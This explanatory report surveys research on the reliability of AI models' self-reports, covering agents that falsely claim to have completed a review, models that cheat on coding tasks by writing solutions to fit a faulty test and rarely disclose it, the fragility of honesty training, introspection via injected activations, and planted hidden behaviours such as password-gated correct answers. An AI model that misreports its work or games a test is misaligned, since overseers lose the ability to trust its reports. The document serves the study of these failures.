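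It is uncertain how far such training carries over to other tasks. A model that has learned to admit that a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it skipped a file. The GPT-5.6 models came out after OpenAI's changes for o3, but in Smyth and colleagues' tests they falsely claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. The share of misleading reports rises to 93.6% when it includes those that didn't mention the gap. The training may still have helped, since nobody knows how the models would have done without it. The tests also didn't ask for a separate confession.

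Some newer results are much better. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that included a test contradicting the rest of the task. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts and reported the contradiction in 238. GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 264 of 360 attempts, for example by writing a solution to satisfy the faulty test. They clearly explained the contradiction to the user in only 27% of those cases.

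A rate of 238 out of 240 is nearly perfect. It shows that the two Claude models reported an obstacle honestly, but not that they would admit to misconduct, because they had no cheating to confess. It also can't be compared directly with the 59% rate of misleading reports from the older Claude Opus 5, because the tasks were too different.

Feng and colleagues found that honest reporting can be fragile. They took a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, that had already learned to admit when its answer was wrong, and trained it to solve arithmetic puzzles by combining four numbers to reach a target. This training rewarded only correct answers. They repeated it 20 times with different random choices.

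The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzles, solving between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues kept the data and random choices the same and changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which slightly altered the rounding. This alone made the admission rate vary from 19% to 85%.

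Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour when it got an answer wrong reduced this variation, but the small models then solved somewhat fewer puzzles. Reporting also varied widely in larger models of up to 32 billion parameters, though their puzzle-solving was less stable too. Even these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and OpenAI's confession training rewards honesty directly, which may make it more stable. Still, a company shouldn't assume that a model's reports will be as accurate after an update just because the new version does equally well on its tasks.

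### Can models observe themselves?

Most of the reports discussed so far describe logged actions. Anthropic has also studied whether models can detect something about their own internal processing, which ordinary logs don't record. If they can, their explanations might become more useful as evidence.

The difficulty is knowing whether such a report is right. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by putting something there to detect:

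1. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, in response to a prompt about a word such as "dust".
2. Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern associated with "dust".
3. Add that pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it notices an injected thought, and what the thought is about.

With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named a word injected into its activations in about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't work out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. This is evidence of a limited ability, but Lindsey says that "failures of introspection remain the norm".

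Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a report of a past action. The researchers inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally, the model called it an accident. But if they also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activations from before the reply, the model tended to say the word was intentional. It seems to have used information about its earlier processing, but its report was still wrong because the researchers had inserted the word.

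Training can improve this kind of detection considerably. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a model trained for the task detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. The 20% and 95.5% figures come from different models and methods, so the gap between them doesn't necessarily show rapid progress. *Can LLMs Introspect?* also questions whether detection means that a model observes its own states, since the model may only be reacting to something irregular.

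Other researchers have trained models to report tendencies acquired in training. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes training many versions of a model, each with a known behaviour, such as answering maths questions correctly only when given a password. The researchers then trained an adapter, a small add-on to the model's parameters, that made each version describe its own behaviour. A later method, in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), had an average success rate of 66%, compared with 39% for the earlier adapters. The earlier adapters were also erratic, always identifying one of two very similar planted behaviours (switching to French and inserting French) and never the other.

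These improvements are substantial, but they concern injected patterns and trained tendencies, not individual past actions. Even perfect introspection wouldn't let a model in a new session recall a refund it issued last week.

In each case, the researchers could measure accuracy only because they had evidence that didn't come from the model's report. Smyth and colleagues had logs of which files the agents opened, Feng and colleagues could check the arithmetic, and Lindsey knew which word had been injected.

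*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes attempts to get models to confess to behaviours planted in training. The rate of confession varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. A control model with no planted behaviour gave a detailed confession to harmful goals, such as maximising user engagement and collecting data. The researchers knew this confession was false because they had trained the model themselves. A company questioning its agent after an incident would need the logs to tell whether a confession was true.
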